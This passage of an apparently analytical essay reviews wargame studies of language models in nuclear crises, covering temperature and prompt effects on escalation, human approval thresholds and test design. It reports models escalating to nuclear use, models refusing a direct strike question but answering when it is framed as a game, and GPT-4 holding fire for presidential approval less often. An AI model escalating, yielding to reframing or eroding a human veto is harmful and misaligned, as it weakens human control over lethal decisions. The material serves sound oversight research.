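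One setting they changed was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. If an option has probability p at a temperature of 1, and there is only one alternative, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear attack at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that chance to about 0.01 per cent. But if the chance starts at 60 per cent, the same change raises it to 69 per cent. Lower temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps only if its most likely choice is safe. Real models choose words rather than whole actions, so the effect on their decisions is less regular.

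Elbaum and Panter compared the average escalation score per nation over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | Not stated | −8% |
| Model first writes about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
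| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best and eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. In the original version, each nation took about 32 actions per run, of which an average of 0.08 were nuclear. Across eight nations and ten runs, that is about six nuclear actions out of 2,560.

These numbers are an argument for requiring human approval only above a threshold. A person who had to approve every action would face 2,560 requests, compared with six if only nuclear actions needed approval. However, the smaller steps that led to those six would go unchecked.

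Elbaum and Panter argue from their results that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one small model in one scenario. Some escalation remained in every version, and the game did not measure whether nations achieved their aims. More importantly, all eight nations received the same change, whereas a real government can change only its own model. Its opponents might then exploit that model's restraint, as happened to GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games.

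Instructions can push a model toward escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the AI players choose their own goals. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game escalated to nuclear war only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

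League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot rule out disposition as the cause. Their game also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's had them choose from a list. Players given a list with many violent options may choose violence simply because the options are there.

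Whether a model refuses can depend on how the question is worded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a contest over an imaginary resource. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. All nine engaged with the same decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. A commander who relied on a model's refusal as a safeguard could lose that safeguard by rephrasing the question, perhaps without meaning to.

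If one sentence in the instructions can change the outcome this much, the person who writes them may have more influence than the person who approves the actions. A staff officer who tells a model to "settle the dispute on our terms" has made an important decision about escalation, and the later approval screen may not show it.

### Whether models can stand in for people

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the Stanford game, each simulating whole teams of experts. GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models did not imitate the human teams better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to let the AI choose targets while a human fired. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4o to let the AI fire by itself.

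When the briefing included the President's priorities, GPT-4 was 24 percentage points less likely to hold fire until the President approved. One of those priorities was to avoid escalation, but protecting American lives came first. An instruction meant to restrain a model can therefore weaken a human veto if the model gives more weight to another part of the instruction.

The simulated discussions were poor. Players stated their views briefly and rarely disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted when the researchers told the models to make them argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the teams' decisions. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for human teams, which can be cautious or reckless depending on who is in them. Lamparth and colleagues expected newer models to hold better discussions but were less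 sure that the unpredictable preferences would go away.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models would solve the problem, arguing that even a model that could mirror how people decide would not capture how weird people are. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay for War on the Rocks, argue that language models playing wargames provide data about language models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's games to predict what presidents would do, but a much weaker one to using them to study what a model might recommend to a president, because then the model's behaviour is what the researcher wants to know.

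Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that no wargame run with language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that the proper use of such games is to stress-test the models. One danger Matlin lists is escalation through adjudication, where a model also decides what happens after each move. In Rivera and colleagues' game, a language model summarized each day's events. If such a summary describes a patrol as an attack, the other nations respond to an attack that nobody ordered, and the players appear more aggressive than they were.

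In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) examines whether an AI can play a believable opponent in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. This is useful for training officers, but the people play against the model. Testing a veto requires them to be on the same side, with the model proposing actions and a person able to stop them.

### What a direct test would take

| Game | Players | Position of the human check | Pace of escalation |
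|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People | Players chose it | Named as a cause of escalation |
| Lamparth and colleagues | People, and models separately | Players chose it, then the script overrode them | Not measured |
| CSIS | People | Fixed, with humans in charge | Set by the script |
| Tarraf and colleagues | People | Differed between vehicles | Not the subject |
| Rivera and colleagues | Models | No human check | Scored by simulated day |
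| Elbaum and Panter | Models | No human check | Scored by simulated day |
| Payne | Models | No human check | Counted in turns |
| League and Dawson | Models | No human check | Compared by outcome |

A direct test with human teams would need many more players. Suppose that 60 per cent of crises reach the first shot under monitoring and 40 per cent under approval. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 95 teams for each design, or 285 in total if they also tested audit. At Stanford's average of four or five people a team, that would be nearly 1,300 experts, about six times as many as took part there.

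A wargame with more players would still be artificial, because nobody in it expects to die. League and Dawson point out that games also give players a strong bias towards action, contrary to reality. People who have given up a day to manage a crisis may be reluctant to spend it waiting. This could make a veto look less effective than it would be in a real crisis, where doing nothing for an hour is often the easiest choice.

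In a cheaper experiment, AI models could play both navies while one officer oversees one model's use of weapons. Each officer would play several short crises, some under approval and some under monitoring, in random order. A few would include a false radar picture. The researchers would record the seconds to the first shot and the share of false alarms that the officer stopped. Since each officer would play under both designs, the comparison would need fewer people. Its main weakness would be that an officer who plays ten crises in an afternoon expects trouble in every one, unlike someone watching a reliable system on a quiet night.
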